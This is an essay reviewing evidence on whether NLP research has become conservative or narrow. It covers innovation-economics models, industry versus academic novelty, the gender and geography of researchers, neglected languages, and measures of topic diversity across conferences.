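Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, find a distortion even when inventors keep the full value of their work. Two researchers and two problems are enough to illustrate their argument. Suppose the problems are worth 20 and 10, and a researcher working alone solves either one with probability 0.4. If both researchers work on the same problem, the probability that it is solved rises only to 0.5, because they duplicate much of each other's work.

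If the two groups work on different problems, the expected total is 0.4 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 = 12. If both choose the bigger problem, it is 0.5 × 20 = 10. Both still choose the bigger problem because each expects half of 10, or 5, from it and would expect only 4 from switching to the smaller one. Part of what each group gains from the bigger problem comes at the other's expense.

Too many researchers therefore work on "hot" problems, the ones with the highest expected return for the effort. Hopenhayn and Squintani roughly estimate that distributing the same researchers better across problems would raise the total value of their work by up to about 20%. This estimate excludes a further loss, which they think could be much larger, from researchers rushing to work on good problems now. A good problem left unsolved this year will still be worth solving next year, but anyone who waits risks losing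 it to a rival.

The model describes a bias towards popular research, which is not always conservative. A hot problem may be an easy one, so the model could explain a rush for small, quick results, but also, equally well, one towards a bold new approach that everybody believes in.

Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, also find that the bias can go either way. Firms race to make easy discoveries of lower value, but they also pursue difficult inventions if they can keep more of the value. Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2020), in *Crises and the Direction of Innovation*, illustrate the race with a choice between a good solution that takes a year and a weaker one available at once, where whichever comes first makes the other worthless.

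Suppose the good solution is worth 90, after allowing for the delay, and the weaker one is worth 20. A firm with no competitors works on the good solution. If several firms work on it, each has an equal chance of finishing first. That chance is worth 22.5 to each of four firms but only 18 to each of five, so with five firms, any of them would do better to switch to the weaker solution.

Bryan and colleagues applied a fuller version of this model to the first half-year of Covid-19 research. Vaccines were harder to develop than other treatments but more valuable. When the epidemic became global in March 2020, work on other treatments rose sharply, while new vaccine projects appeared at the same rate as before. They estimate that 77% more firms would have worked on vaccines without the distortion. The figure depends heavily on the model, and some firms may have avoided vaccines because they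 expected to keep less of the benefit, as in the first example.

### Does size make a firm more cautious?

These models give little support to the idea that concentrated resources make research more cautious. A company that employed both of Hopenhayn and Squintani's researchers would assign them to different projects, because that yields 12 rather than 10. A company that expected to make the next few improvements itself would have less reason to neglect the future technology in Acemoglu's model. Bryan and colleagues note that in their model, firms with more research capacity are less likely to switch to quick projects of low value. Hopenhayn and Squintani mention a later model, however, in which a merger reduces overinvestment in the more profitable project but does not correct underinvestment in the one that society needs more.

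Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, apply the same economic ideas to AI and are more worried about companies. They argue that commercial researchers have especially strong reasons to prefer technology that they can deploy readily and reuse in many markets. Here they rely mainly on management research on how established firms refine a familiar approach and neglect radical alternatives.

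There is some evidence that large firms prefer safe research. In *Big firms have different incentives*, Clancy reports that larger firms produce fewer innovations per research dollar than smaller ones, and that these innovations are more incremental. This may make commercial sense, because a company with a billion users gains far more from a small change that makes translations 1% better than a start-up does. The larger company will therefore pay for many small changes that the start-up would skip.

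*Standing on the Shoulders of Midgets* (Cabral, 2016) reaches almost the opposite conclusion with a model of one dominant firm and one small rival. Under certain conditions, greater dominance leads to less incremental innovation and more disruptive innovation, because the dominant position is worth more to whoever wins it. The attempts to win it come mostly from firms that are behind, since a firm that already leads in both sales and technology would only be replacing itself.

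Cabral also considers what happens when the dominant firm can buy its rival's technology. The rival can then profit from a modest improvement by selling it, so it has less to gain from displacing the leader. Allowing buyouts therefore increases incremental innovation and reduces disruptive innovation. When buyouts are allowed, though, greater dominance can increase both kinds. Because reasonable models give such different results, theory alone cannot establish whether rich NLP groups prefer safe research.

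### Waves of routine and adventurous work

NLP researchers interviewed by Gururaja and colleagues described when the field turns to safe work. In their account, an important paper starts a wave of research, and in the exploit phase, researchers apply the new method to one task after another. Interviewees called this following the bandwagon, or picking the low-hanging fruit. One compared the rush after BERT to computer vision after AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, when every other paper seemed to fine-tune such a network on a new dataset.

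Interviewees thought this work was useful for showing where a method helps and where an obvious idea unexpectedly fails. But the results become less surprising and harder to publish, and as the field grows, another group is more likely to publish the same idea first. Researchers then enter the explore phase, in which some study the method's flaws, such as bias or its need for data, and others try new designs, until one of them starts the next wave.

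If this account is right, many conservative papers may appear simply because researchers are following up on a recent, very good idea. A field without companies would go through the same phases. Stronger evidence that companies are steering research would be an exploit phase that lasts longer than it used to, or fewer researchers leaving the main method when that phase ends.

Several interviewees thought that the latest wave had concentrated the field on fewer methods than earlier waves had. One complained that "everybody collapses on this one approach" and abandons everything else. These are impressions, and the interviews did not measure how long the phases lasted.

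### Reputation and peer review

Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis expect the leading groups to be especially cautious because they have the most status to lose. However, most interviewees who discussed exploit work gave it low status. A mid-career researcher was happy to leave higher benchmark scores to graduate students and "do interesting stuff" instead. Others had taken on safe projects early in their careers as insurance against longer, riskier ones. People without a reputation seem to have more reason to play safe, while established researchers seem freer to take risks. Tenure gives professors further protection.

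A famous professor's group may still produce mostly conservative papers if its students write most of them. Safe work also attracts citations. When Gururaja and colleagues asked one researcher to identify their own exploit work, the researcher joked that they could sort their papers on Google Scholar from most to least cited. A group can therefore depend on such papers for its standing even if it thinks little of them.

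Some interviewees blamed peer review, because reviewers have a stake in the success of current methods. One said that an attempt to break with those methods would get bad reviews, "and that's fatal these days". Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis argue that if nearly every published paper has to beat the previous best benchmark score, researchers will drop difficult questions in favour of small adjustments that raise the score.

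Interviewees blamed the field's growth more often than peer review itself. ACL venues published work by 715 people in 1980 and 17,829 in 2022. A senior industry researcher said most reviewers are now junior and have not seen the effort that went into earlier papers. Young researchers also feel pressure to publish quickly, and unusual work takes longer to get started.

One industry researcher found it difficult to publish papers at these conferences "that have ideas in them". The researcher was accusing academic reviewers of being too conservative, which is the reverse of the usual complaint about industry. But the same person also spoke of leaving benchmark scores to students, so the two remarks should count as one opinion.

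Some researchers can ignore reviewers' habits more easily than others. A company researcher whose unusual paper is rejected may still be able to use the idea in a product, while a doctoral student from a little-known university needs the publication to get a job. Peer review may therefore make researchers with fewer resources more cautious than those with more.

### Whether scaling up is routine

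The richest laboratories are best known for scaling up, which means training larger models for longer on more data. Whether their research is conservative depends largely on whether this counts as routine work, and the interviewees disagreed about that.

Some saw scaling as a reliable way to turn more resources into a more capable model. One said that it was "super simple" once you had the GPU. Another agreed that scaling could show what was possible but considered it a bad way to achieve the field's goals. In this person's view, the exploratory work begins afterwards, when researchers look for efficient ways to match the large model's performance.

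A minority considered recent scaling exploratory. One argued that larger models used to bring diminishing returns but now also showed new abilities. Others thought their colleagues underestimated the engineering involved, and said skilled people were a major part of what scaling requires. Those who found the work difficult and its results surprising also gave it higher status.

Part of the disagreement may be about timing. The first team to train a model a hundred times larger than usual has little idea what will happen. By the fifth such model, a team can forecast the results fairly well from earlier runs, so the work is conservative under the definition used here. The two sides may also be thinking of different results. A team might accurately predict a model's average score and still be surprised that the model can write a working program.

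Financial risk makes it harder to tell whether a well-resourced group is doing safe research. A company that spends a billion dollars on a familiar method could lose the money if customers prefer a rival's product, even though the research may be routine.

### Gambles by company laboratories

The history of the transformer, today's dominant method, is strong evidence against the view that companies avoid risk. In 2017, most leading translation systems processed a sentence one word after another. Google's transformer replaced this step-by-step processing rather than extending it, and relied on attention, a mechanism that lets a network relate all the words in a passage to one another at once.

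OpenAI took a risk on size with GPT-3 in 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2 had the year before, and nobody could be sure that the result would justify the cost. Klinger and colleagues are concerned about companies' influence, but they acknowledge that large technology firms have produced some of AI's biggest breakthroughs.

A large budget can pay for failures. A university group that spends its only grant on the risky alternative from the first example has a 70% chance of ending up with nothing. A company that funds ten independent projects with the same odds has a 97% chance that at least one will succeed (1 − 0.7¹⁰). But its expected reward from each project is still only 3, so the company can afford the risk but has no more reason to take it than the university group does. It would have a reason if it could keep much more of the value,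 for instance by using the same invention in a search engine, a translation service and a phone.

These successes are also a biased sample, since people remember the transformer and forget the company projects that failed or were never ambitious. GPT-3 is an imperfect example of a rich incumbent taking a risk. OpenAI had a billion dollars from Microsoft, but it was a young company with much less to protect than Google, so it resembles the small rival in Cabral's model at least as much as the dominant firm.

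Companies' incentives may also have changed since then. Nolan reports that Google DeepMind has organised itself more tightly around Gemini. Several other companies now sell rival models, and in the racing example, a fifth competitor was enough to make the quick, weaker solution more attractive than the good one. The laboratories that took risks in 2017 and 2020 may therefore be more cautious now, despite having far more money.

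### How novel company papers are

A fairer comparison would include ordinary papers as well as famous ones. *Exploring Novelty Differences between Industry and Academia* (Zhao, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) compared 17,783 papers from the ACL, EMNLP and NAACL conferences and 25,305 American patents on language processing, all from 2000 to 2022. It classed a paper as academic or industrial if all its authors worked in that sector, and as joint if it had authors from both.

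They measured novelty by looking for unusual combinations of methods, tools, datasets and evaluation metrics. A program extracted the names of these from each full text. SciBERT, a version of BERT trained on scientific writing, then turned each name into a list of numbers so the researchers could calculate how far apart two names were in meaning. They labelled the most distant tenth of pairs novel. A document's score is the share of its pairs with that label. For example, a paper that mentions six names has 15 pairs, and it scores 0.2 if three of them are novel.

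| Authors | Papers | Average score | Patents | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 11,965 | 0.1013 | 470 | 0.1373 |
| Industry | 1,409 | 0.0987 | 21,669 | 0.1146 |
| Joint | 3,652 | 0.1015 | 71 | 0.1427 |

Academic and industry papers are almost equally novel on average. After adjusting for the year and the numbers of authors, institutions and names, Zhao and colleagues could not distinguish the gap from chance. Academic papers had 23% higher odds of being among the most novel tenth of their year, but the evidence for this is weak. Joint papers did not differ clearly from industry papers. Companies made more unusual combinations involving datasets, perhaps because they have data that universities lack.

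Academics had a clearer lead in patents, with 45% higher odds of reaching the top tenth after similar adjustments. But they held fewer than 500 of the 25,305 patents. Companies patent routinely, while universities may patent only their most unusual ideas.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the small gap between papers to rigorous peer review at the three conferences. That fits the interviewees' complaint that reviewers hold everyone to current norms. If companies and universities differ in how adventurous they are, the difference may be greater in unpublished work.

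The score is also a poor measure of conservative research. A paper that fine-tunes BERT on an obscure dataset and reports an unusual metric could score highly despite being typical exploit work, while one that trains a familiar design at a hundred times the usual size could score badly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they had no accepted standard, such as expert judgements, to check their scores against. Their categories also do not separate rich groups from poor ones, since a start-up with four GPUs counts as industry and Stanford counts as academia.

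Disruption may be closer to what the critics have in mind. Researchers who study citations call a paper disruptive if later authors cite it without also citing the work it built on, which suggests it has replaced that work. Zhao and colleagues credit companies' participation in the main AI conferences with many disruptive innovations, citing a 2024 study by Liang and others but giving no figures. According to their summary, the study also found that academic teams produced more novel papers and industry teams more high-impact ones, while mixed teams tended to resemble industry teams.

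Team size may also matter. Zhao and colleagues cite Wu and others, who suggested in 2019 that small teams are more likely to disrupt science and technology with new ideas, while large teams tend to develop existing ones. Rich groups can afford larger teams, so they may do more conservative work even if they aren't afraid to fail.

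## Who the influential researchers are and whether it affects what they study

Acemoglu's remedy for neglected ideas depends on researchers having different skills, expectations and tastes. Critics say that the influential people in NLP are too similar, since most are men and most work at wealthy institutions in a few countries. A list of authors is enough to check this, but it is much harder to show that people from other backgrounds would study different topics. A researcher in Nairobi and one in New York may both fine-tune the same model on the same English benchmark because both need a publication.

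### Women's share of papers, citations and topics

Mohammad estimated in *Gender Gap in Natural Language Processing Research* (2020) that 29.7% of NLP authors from 1965 to 2019 were women. Women made up 29.2% of first authors, who usually do most of the work, and 25.5% of last authors, who are often supervisors. These shares had not risen since 2006. They were close to women's share of scientists worldwide, about 30%, and higher than in many other areas of computer science.

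Mohammad inferred authors' gender from a partly hand-checked list of authors and from first names that belong to one gender at least 95% of the time. This covered 76% of authors. The method works less well for Chinese names, so the estimate is weakest for a growing part of the field.

Papers with a female first author had 37.6 citations on average, compared with 50.4 for papers with a male first author. The medians were much closer, at 11 and 13, so a few very heavily cited papers by men probably account for most of the difference. Men were cited more at every career stage and in 54 of 66 topics. The gap was widest for papers from the 1990s and had narrowed by 2010–2016.

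Women and men also tended to work on somewhat different subjects. Women were more often first authors of papers on dialogue, summarisation and language resources, and less often of papers on parsing and language models. But Mohammad found no clear link between a topic's popularity and the share of its first authors who were women. The data end in 2019, before language models became dominant in the field, so this may have changed.

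To see who is prominent in particular topics, Tint (2026), in *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'*, entered 15 keywords into the ACL Anthology's search engine and looked up the gender and workplace of the top 50 authors for each. Women made up 34% of the authors for "bias", "fairness" and "ethics", but only 18% for the other twelve keywords, such as "machine translation" and "semantic parsing". North American institutions employed 48% of the fairness authors and 40% of the rest, while Asian institutions employed 10% and 27% respectively. Only two of the 750 authors worked in Africa.

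The gap of 16 percentage points between the shares of women is too large to be explained by chance, but the sample is odd. The search engine favours pages that use a keyword prominently and recently, which does not measure influence. No author appeared under more than one keyword, even though topics such as "language models" and "word embeddings" overlap and well-known researchers usually work on several. The lists may therefore have missed many of the most influential researchers.

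The ACL could provide better figures. According to Tint, the ACL's latest public membership statistics are from 2017, when 24% of members were women, and do not break members down by topic.

If Tint's numbers are roughly right, gender and research topic are linked, but not necessarily because women bring new questions to NLP. Tint suggests that some women choose fairness research because bias affects them, while others end up there because it has more role models and a friendlier atmosphere. In the second case, recruiting more women would do little to change what the rest of the field studies unless other areas also became more welcoming.

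### Where researchers work, and the rise of China

*Geographic Citation Gaps in NLP Research* (Rungta, Singh and colleagues, 2022) examined roughly 70,000 papers. North America and Western Europe produced 65% of them, while Africa, South America and South-East Asia together produced 3.7%.

Citations are uneven even among the ten countries that publish the most papers. Rungta and colleagues compared citations at 13 conferences, journals and other venues. At all 13, the median American paper had more citations than the overall median, while the median Chinese and Indian papers had fewer. Differences in subject do not seem to explain this. In sentiment analysis, for instance, the median American paper had 7 citations and the median Chinese paper had 4.

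Chinese papers may have fallen short partly because they had less time to collect citations. They were probably newer on average, and these comparisons did not match papers by year. Researchers in each of the ten countries also cited papers from their own country most, which helps a country that already publishes a lot.

*A Material Lens on Coloniality in NLP* (Held, Harris and colleagues, 2023) groups countries differently but finds a similar imbalance. Institutions in Western Europe and in former British settler colonies, such as the United States, have published more than 60% of NLP papers throughout the field's history.

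China's share of papers depends heavily on the type of research. Chinese institutions produced 29.4% of recent papers presenting a new model or method, but only about 3.5% of papers at LREC, a conference on datasets and evaluation. LREC's European organiser had held it outside Europe only once, so travel may explain part of the difference. Still, China's share of modelling papers makes it misleading to describe the researchers at the centre of the field as simply Western.

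China's rise has not made the field much more open to other countries. China and the United States accounted for more than half of the papers that mentioned Nvidia hardware. African institutions produced 0.28% of the modelling papers and South American ones 0.33%, although those regions have 16.4% of the world's internet users. These counts stop in 2022, before Chinese open-weight models became widely used.

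### How few languages get attention

The languages researchers study are the best test of whether a narrow group of researchers produces a narrow agenda, because it is easier to identify which language a paper studies than to judge how original it is. In *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) sorted 2,485 languages into six classes by how much plain text and labelled data each had. They estimated plain text from the number of Wikipedia pages, and labelled data, such as sentences with their grammar marked up, from the number of entries in two large catalogues.

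| Available data | Languages | Speakers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Warlpiri |
| Some text, almost no labelled data | 222 | 1.0 billion | Bhojpuri |
| A small amount of labelled data | 19 | 300 million | Zulu |
| Plenty of text, too little labelled data | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian |
| Plenty of text, more labelled data | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian |
| The most of both | 7 | 2.5 billion | English |

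About 88% of the languages had almost no data. Many of these have few speakers, but that does not fully explain the shortage. Joshi and colleagues found that the catalogues listed 69 datasets for Dutch, which has 29 million native speakers, and two for Somali, which has 18 million.

The catalogues understated how much data some languages had. Ranathunga and de Silva (2022), in *Some Languages are More Equal than Others*, repeated the classification with datasets from Hugging Face, which people can use without paying a membership fee. This moved 87 languages to a different class, 84 of them upwards. Azerbaijani went from the second-lowest class to the second-highest.

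Joshi and colleagues found that several major conferences covered a wider range of languages in the 2010s than before. But the number of papers was also growing rapidly, and a conference with a thousand papers will cover more rare languages than one with a hundred, even if most authors still study English. Held and colleagues adjusted for this growth and found that attention was spread across languages about as unevenly as when the ACL first published its proceedings.

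Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, tracked models for 6,003 languages on Hugging Face from 2020 to 2025. English gained up to 50,000 models in a year, while the languages at the bottom gained about four.

When languages are ranked by their number of models, the number falls with rank in a regular way, but faster after about rank 116. Before that point, doubling the rank (from 20th to 40th, say) cuts the expected number of models by a little under half. Beyond it, doubling the rank cuts the number by more than two thirds. Nearly all the languages ranked above that point are official languages supported by schools and publishers.

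Occhini and colleagues describe the divide as widening exponentially, but part of that widening would occur even if every language grew at the same rate. If English went from 1,000 models to 10,000 and Igbo from one to ten, the difference would grow tenfold while the ratio stayed the same. Stronger evidence of a divide is that English has about ten times as many models as the pattern for other languages predicts. However, many of these models may be minor variations on one another, and uploading one takes much less work than writing a paper. The counts are therefore better evidence about what developers build than about what researchers find interesting, although Occhini and colleagues found similar concentration in the benchmarks that ACL papers use.

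### What determines which languages researchers study

The number of people who speak a language does not predict research attention as well as it should if researchers simply followed need. Among languages with at least one model, the number of speakers explained only about 30% of the variation in Occhini and colleagues' data. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, had as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million.

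*Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig, 2021) compares two predictors of the number of NLP papers about each language: its number of users and their combined economic output. Economic output gave a substantially smaller error. This does not make population irrelevant, since the two measures overlap a good deal and a language with more speakers usually has a larger economy.

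*Quantifying the Dialect Gap and its Correlates Across Languages* (2023) compares how well language technology handles different dialects of the same language. Economic output had a small effect on translation quality, and the effect varied from one model to another. This doesn't contradict the finding about the number of papers on a language, because translation quality for a dialect is a different outcome.

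Companies seeking customers and academics studying their own language would both produce more research on the languages of wealthy speakers. German speakers, for example, are attractive customers, and Germany also has many universities full of German-speaking researchers. Even a perfect correlation between research on a language and its speakers' wealth would therefore not settle whether researchers' backgrounds matter. Cases in which the two influences would favor different languages are more informative.

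Some explain the choice of languages by researchers' own tastes and traditions. Latin, Ancient Greek and Old English have far more models than one would expect from their numbers of speakers, and Esperanto also gets a lot of attention. Microsoft released a translator for Klingon, a language invented for *Star Trek*, in May 2013, when Somali, Cantonese and Igbo had no machine translation. A group of developers from Lagos and Mogadishu would probably have chosen a different order.

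Others point to the influence of funders. Research on the languages of the Soviet Union surged between 1960 and 1980, as did research on Middle Eastern languages between 2000 and 2010. Held and colleagues attribute both surges to conflicts with the United States, and note that the number of researchers based in those regions did not rise in proportion. Occhini and colleagues credit the European Union's support for minority languages with the unusually high number of models for some very small languages, North Saami and its relatives in Finland.

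Where researchers are based also seems to affect which language varieties they study. African American English has received more attention in NLP than Jamaican Patois or Haitian Creole, and Held and colleagues attribute this to the dominance of American institutions. But they add that Black communities often have no part in the research.

China's rise in the field seems to have added its standard language to the research agenda but done little for most of its other languages. Chinese is one of the few non-European languages with a large body of research, but Wu Chinese, with about 80 million speakers, had just ten models.

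Research on other sciences supports a link between researchers' backgrounds and what they study. Rungta and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Koning and others, which found that women's patents focus more on women's health. In natural language processing, this finding probably applies best to research on particular languages. A woman may know a medical problem from experience, and a Somali speaker can hear at once what is wrong with a translation into Somali. It is less obvious why either would take a different approach to making training faster.

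The rewards also differ. An inventor who notices a neglected group may find a market, but Blasi and colleagues found that NLP papers covering more languages received no more citations, whatever their year, venue or subfield. NLP researchers may therefore have the same personal interest in a neglected subject as the inventors did, but less reason to act on it.

### Cultural dominance and the colonial critique

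Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis argue that when a few institutions set the research agenda, their culture and languages come to dominate too. A phrase like "natural language understanding" sounds universal but hides assumptions about which languages are worth understanding. On this view, the harm is greater in NLP than in most sciences because NLP studies language itself.

Held and colleagues make a related argument about coloniality, meaning patterns of power that outlast colonial rule, and trace it through the stages of building a language system. Speakers of European languages put their text online early. Dataset makers drew on that text, model builders worked on languages that had datasets, and those left out often lack the hardware to build alternatives. About 80% of internet users now live outside Europe and the former British settler colonies, yet European institutions alone produced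 60.3% of LREC papers.

Their most convincing example is XQuAD, a question-answering test translated from English into other languages. Of its 47 Wikipedia articles, 13 are mainly about North America, 11 about Europe and one about Africa. A system can therefore score well in a new language by answering questions about the Super Bowl, but may fail when a speaker asks about local politics.

The regional figures are less persuasive as evidence of specifically colonial influence, because former colonies are often poor, and poverty alone would leave a country with fewer GPUs and fewer papers. Speakers also do not always want more research. Held and colleagues point out that many communities reject language technology, especially if outsiders control it. *Beyond Good Intentions* (2026) found that only 2% of the multilingual and low-resource papers it analysed gave decolonisation as an aim, while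 55% aimed to serve communities and 48% to fight inequality.

Peer review provides more direct evidence that the field's norms discourage work on languages other than English. *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (Barkhordar, Safa et al., 2026) used a language model to look for unfair comments about a paper's choice of language in 15,645 reviews. In a typical example, a reviewer wanted the method in a paper about Korean tested on Japanese as well, though the paper contained no claims about Japanese. Such comments were substantially more common in reviews of papers on other languages than in reviews of papers on English alone. ACL's guidelines already warn reviewers against such comments.

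Some reviewers praise a paper just for covering a neglected language, but Barkhordar and colleagues found that unfair criticism consistently outweighed unearned praise. Researchers who work on these languages are therefore more likely to be held to a higher standard than a lower one. This bears on Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis's fear that the field will relieve pressure for inclusion by lowering its standards for such work.

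### Researchers who move abroad

Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis also describe how ambitious researchers from poorer countries have to move to a rich institution or fall behind. Their home universities lose them, and once abroad they mostly work on problems far from their own language and culture. A Greek researcher, for example, might spend a decade in California improving English benchmark scores instead of working on Greek.

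This is plausible, and if true, a department could recruit from fifty countries and still have a narrow research agenda. But Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis don't report how many researchers stopped studying their own language after moving. Some may do the opposite and use a richer university's equipment to work on a language that nobody at home could afford to study.

Researchers outside Africa also study African languages. Belay, Hussen and colleagues (2025), who surveyed this research in *The Rise of AfricaNLP*, work at universities in Mexico, Germany, Britain and the United States as well as in Ethiopia, Nigeria and South Africa. Most of the geographical studies record where authors work, which can therefore be a poor guide to the languages they care about.

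### Regional communities and company models

Belay and colleagues found about 2,200 papers on African NLP from 2005 to 2025, by some 4,900 authors. The number of papers grew steadily at first, then much faster after 2019, as grassroots groups became active. The best known of these groups is Masakhane, which aims to strengthen research on African languages "for Africans, by Africans". Held and colleagues single out one of its translation projects as a model of how to give speakers control, because people from the language communities led the work. AmericasNLP has similar aims for Indigenous American languages, as does AI4Bharat for Indian languages.

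This is some of the best evidence that new researchers bring new subjects to the field. Research on African languages grew when Africans organised. The timing does not prove that the groups caused the growth, and Belay and colleagues also credit multilingual pre-trained models, which let researchers get useful results from small amounts of data. Two of the most important, mBERT and XLM-R, came from Google and Facebook. Someone who held a strict version of the critics' argument would not expect American companies to supply tools for this work.

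The companies' coverage was still lopsided. Ranathunga and de Silva counted 217 languages with many speakers and the backing of institutions such as schools or governments. The two models did not cover 129 of them, about half of which were African. Most of the smaller languages the models covered were European.

Occhini and colleagues are more critical, borrowing the term "representation washing" for models that nominally support hundreds of languages but serve many of them badly. They argue that these models also draw investment away from community projects, because funders think the problem is solved. Their own data suggest that multilingual models spread effort more widely, at least nominally. On a scale from 0 (every language has the same resources) to 1 (one language has everything), inequality was 0.910 with these models and 0.966 without them. The data don't measure how well the models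 work.

Company researchers have also helped to expose the problem. All five people who sorted the world's languages into six classes worked for Microsoft Research in India. Their employer was as rich as any in the field, but they lived in a country with hundreds of languages, which may have made the gap harder to overlook.

Projects that need less data and computing power can cover more languages. Blasi and colleagues found published results in about 140 languages for predicting word forms, such as "runs" from "run", a task for which experts around the world can pool small, carefully checked datasets. They found results in only 17 languages for question answering, which needs far more data and computing power. A more diverse group of researchers would still need those resources.

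Newcomers may also change which languages the field studies more than they change its methods. In Belay and colleagues' survey, African papers on part-of-speech tagging fell from 25 in 2020 to 8 in 2024, while those on text generation rose from 14 in 2022 to 40 in 2024. African researchers, like their colleagues elsewhere, were turning to large language models.

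## Whether the range of research topics has narrowed

The turn to large language models extends far beyond African research, but researchers who use the same tool can still ask different questions. Nearly all biologists use microscopes, for example, yet they study very different things. Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis wanted to find out whether the range of topics in NLP had narrowed, but could not. Others have tried to measure the range of topics, though often for AI as a whole.

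### How to measure the range of topics

A field can lose diversity when researchers drop some topics, concentrate on a few of those that remain, or choose topics that resemble one another. A measure that detects one of these changes may miss the others.

Take a field with three topics that attract 50%, 30% and 20% of its papers. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market, adds up the squares of the shares:

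0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38

Subtracting this from 1 gives 0.62, the probability that two papers picked at random are about different topics. If the first topic grows to 80% and the others shrink to 10% each, the probability falls to 0.34. Shannon entropy, a measure from information theory, similarly measures how uncertain a reader would be about the topic of the next paper. Its formula is −Σ p log p, where p is each topic's share. In this example, entropy falls from 1.03 to 0.64.

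Unlike these two formulas, the Rao-Stirling index accounts for how different the topics are. For each pair of topics, it multiplies their two shares by the distance between them, then adds up the results (Σ pᵢpⱼdᵢⱼ, with each pair counted in both orders). If the three topics in the first example are all at a distance of 1 from one another, the index is again 0.62. If the two largest are closely related, with a distance of 0.2 between them, it drops to 0.38.

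Another measure, which the economist Martin Weitzman applied to the conservation of cranes, is the total distance along a family tree of the topics. It does not account for each topic's share of the research, so it cannot detect crowding into a few topics. A field in which almost everyone studies chatbots would still score well if a few people worked on very different topics.

### AI research up to 2020

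Klinger and colleagues applied all these measures to AI papers from arXiv, a website where researchers post work before peer review or without it. They downloaded the site's 1.84 million papers up to August 2020 and picked out those on AI, starting with four of the site's categories and adding papers from other categories that used much of the same vocabulary. They measured the distance between two topics by how often the same papers covered both.

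To find the topics, Klinger and colleagues ran a topic model on about 115,000 abstracts. A topic model is a program that looks for words that tend to occur together, such as "infection", "pandemic" and "virus". An abstract can contain several topics. The program found 750 topics, and they discarded about a quarter of them as too common or too vague to be useful.

Topic diversity rose at first, as researchers applied deep learning to new problems. It levelled off around 2017 and may then have started to fall. The topics also seemed to move closer together. In a network that links topics when papers cover both, the average number of steps between two topics fell from 5.8 in 2013–2016 to 5.2 in 2019–2020. But AI research was growing fast, and the more papers there are, the more likely it is that at least one covers any given pair of topics.

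About 60% of the papers appeared after 2018, so the topic model mostly learned the vocabulary of recent research, which could also have distorted the results. Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis on a sample that corrected for this, with a different topic model, and with a different way of selecting AI papers, and found the stagnation each time. They also followed citations to and from 10,000 of their papers to see what they had missed. The missing papers had a similar mix of topics overall, but those that cited the sample included relatively more work on machine translation, so the main analysis probably under-represents NLP.

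Papers with company authors covered a narrower range of topics than other papers. Companies concentrated on language, computer vision, information retrieval and the hardware for large models, and did less research on health and ethics. Elite American universities, which collaborate most with companies, also covered a fairly narrow range of topics. Klinger and colleagues suggest that smaller universities may help keep the field varied.

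Company papers received 26.5 citations on average, against 13.6 for other papers. The medians were only 1 and 0, so a small number of highly cited papers account for most of both averages. Adjusted for year and collaboration size, company papers had about 2.5 times as many citations as the others. Adjusting for topic as well reduced the ratio to about 2.1, so companies' preference for popular topics explains only a small part of their lead.

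Companies were too few to have narrowed the field on their own. They made up less than a fifth of the institutions taking part in AI papers, and their share of publications had not grown much in recent years. If they were responsible, other researchers must have imitated them or worked with them. Klinger and colleagues suspect that this happened, but they acknowledge that citations are an imperfect sign of imitation.

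These results may not apply to NLP today, because the data cover AI as a whole and end more than two years before ChatGPT's release. Language was also one of the areas whose share of AI research was growing fastest, so AI as a whole could have become less diverse because many people took up NLP, even if NLP itself stayed as varied as before.

Any measure based on shares can make a growing topic look neglected. If a field expands from 1,000 papers a year to 10,000 while a topic's share falls from 10% to 2%, the number of papers on that topic doubles from 100 to 200. Klinger and colleagues concede that their figures may understate the range of ideas that a growing community explores.

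### Language models at NLP conferences

More recent studies cover NLP directly, but their estimates of how many papers are about language models vary widely. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs* (2024) counts any paper that mentions one, which would include a study of sarcasm that uses BERT. For *LLLMs* (2025), a language model judged whether each paper was related to large language models. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, labeled papers by topic using their titles and keywords, which comes closer to recording what a paper is about.

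| Source | Criterion | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs* | Mentions a language model | ACL 2020 | 35% |
| *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs* | Same | EMNLP 2023 | 84% |
| *LLLMs* | Related to large language models | ACL papers, late 2024 | over 75% |
| Khanbayov and Kurban | Has the label "large language models" | ACL 2022 | 0.3% |
| Khanbayov and Kurban | Same | ACL 2025 | 10% |

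The last figure undercounts research on language models, because papers on the subject can carry other labels, such as "retrieval-augmented generation" (letting a model look things up before it answers). Even so, the size of the gap suggests that researchers have converged much more on a tool than on a subject.

According to *LLLMs*, about 35% of the ACL papers related to large language models concentrated on the models' limitations. These made up roughly a quarter of all ACL papers.

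Khanbayov and Kurban examined 80,814 papers from ACL and four other AI conferences between 2017 and 2025, and found signs that research was crowding into fewer topics. At ACL, the five most common topics took a larger share of the papers every year. Papers labeled "large language models" rose from 5 in 2022 to 447 in 2025. Neural machine translation peaked at 64 papers in 2019 and has stayed flat since 2022, while work on correcting grammatical errors or identifying which meaning of a word is intended stagnated or declined. Large language models also rose at NeurIPS, but older topics there, such as reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), kept attracting large numbers of papers.

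Part of the change at ACL may be a change in vocabulary. The label "pre-trained language models" peaked in 2021, then gave way to "large language models". A researcher working on Somali translation in 2019 would have chosen the keyword "machine translation", but might now choose "large language models" for a paper on the same problem. Such relabeling would raise the share of the top five topics even if researchers were still studying the same problems.

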